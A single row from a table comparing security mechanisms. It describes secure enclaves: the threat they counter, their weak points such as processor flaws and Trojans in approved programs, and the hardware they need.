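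| Enclaves | An owner who changes the program or reads the data | Flaws in the processor, Trojans in approved programs | A suitable processor in every untrusted device |
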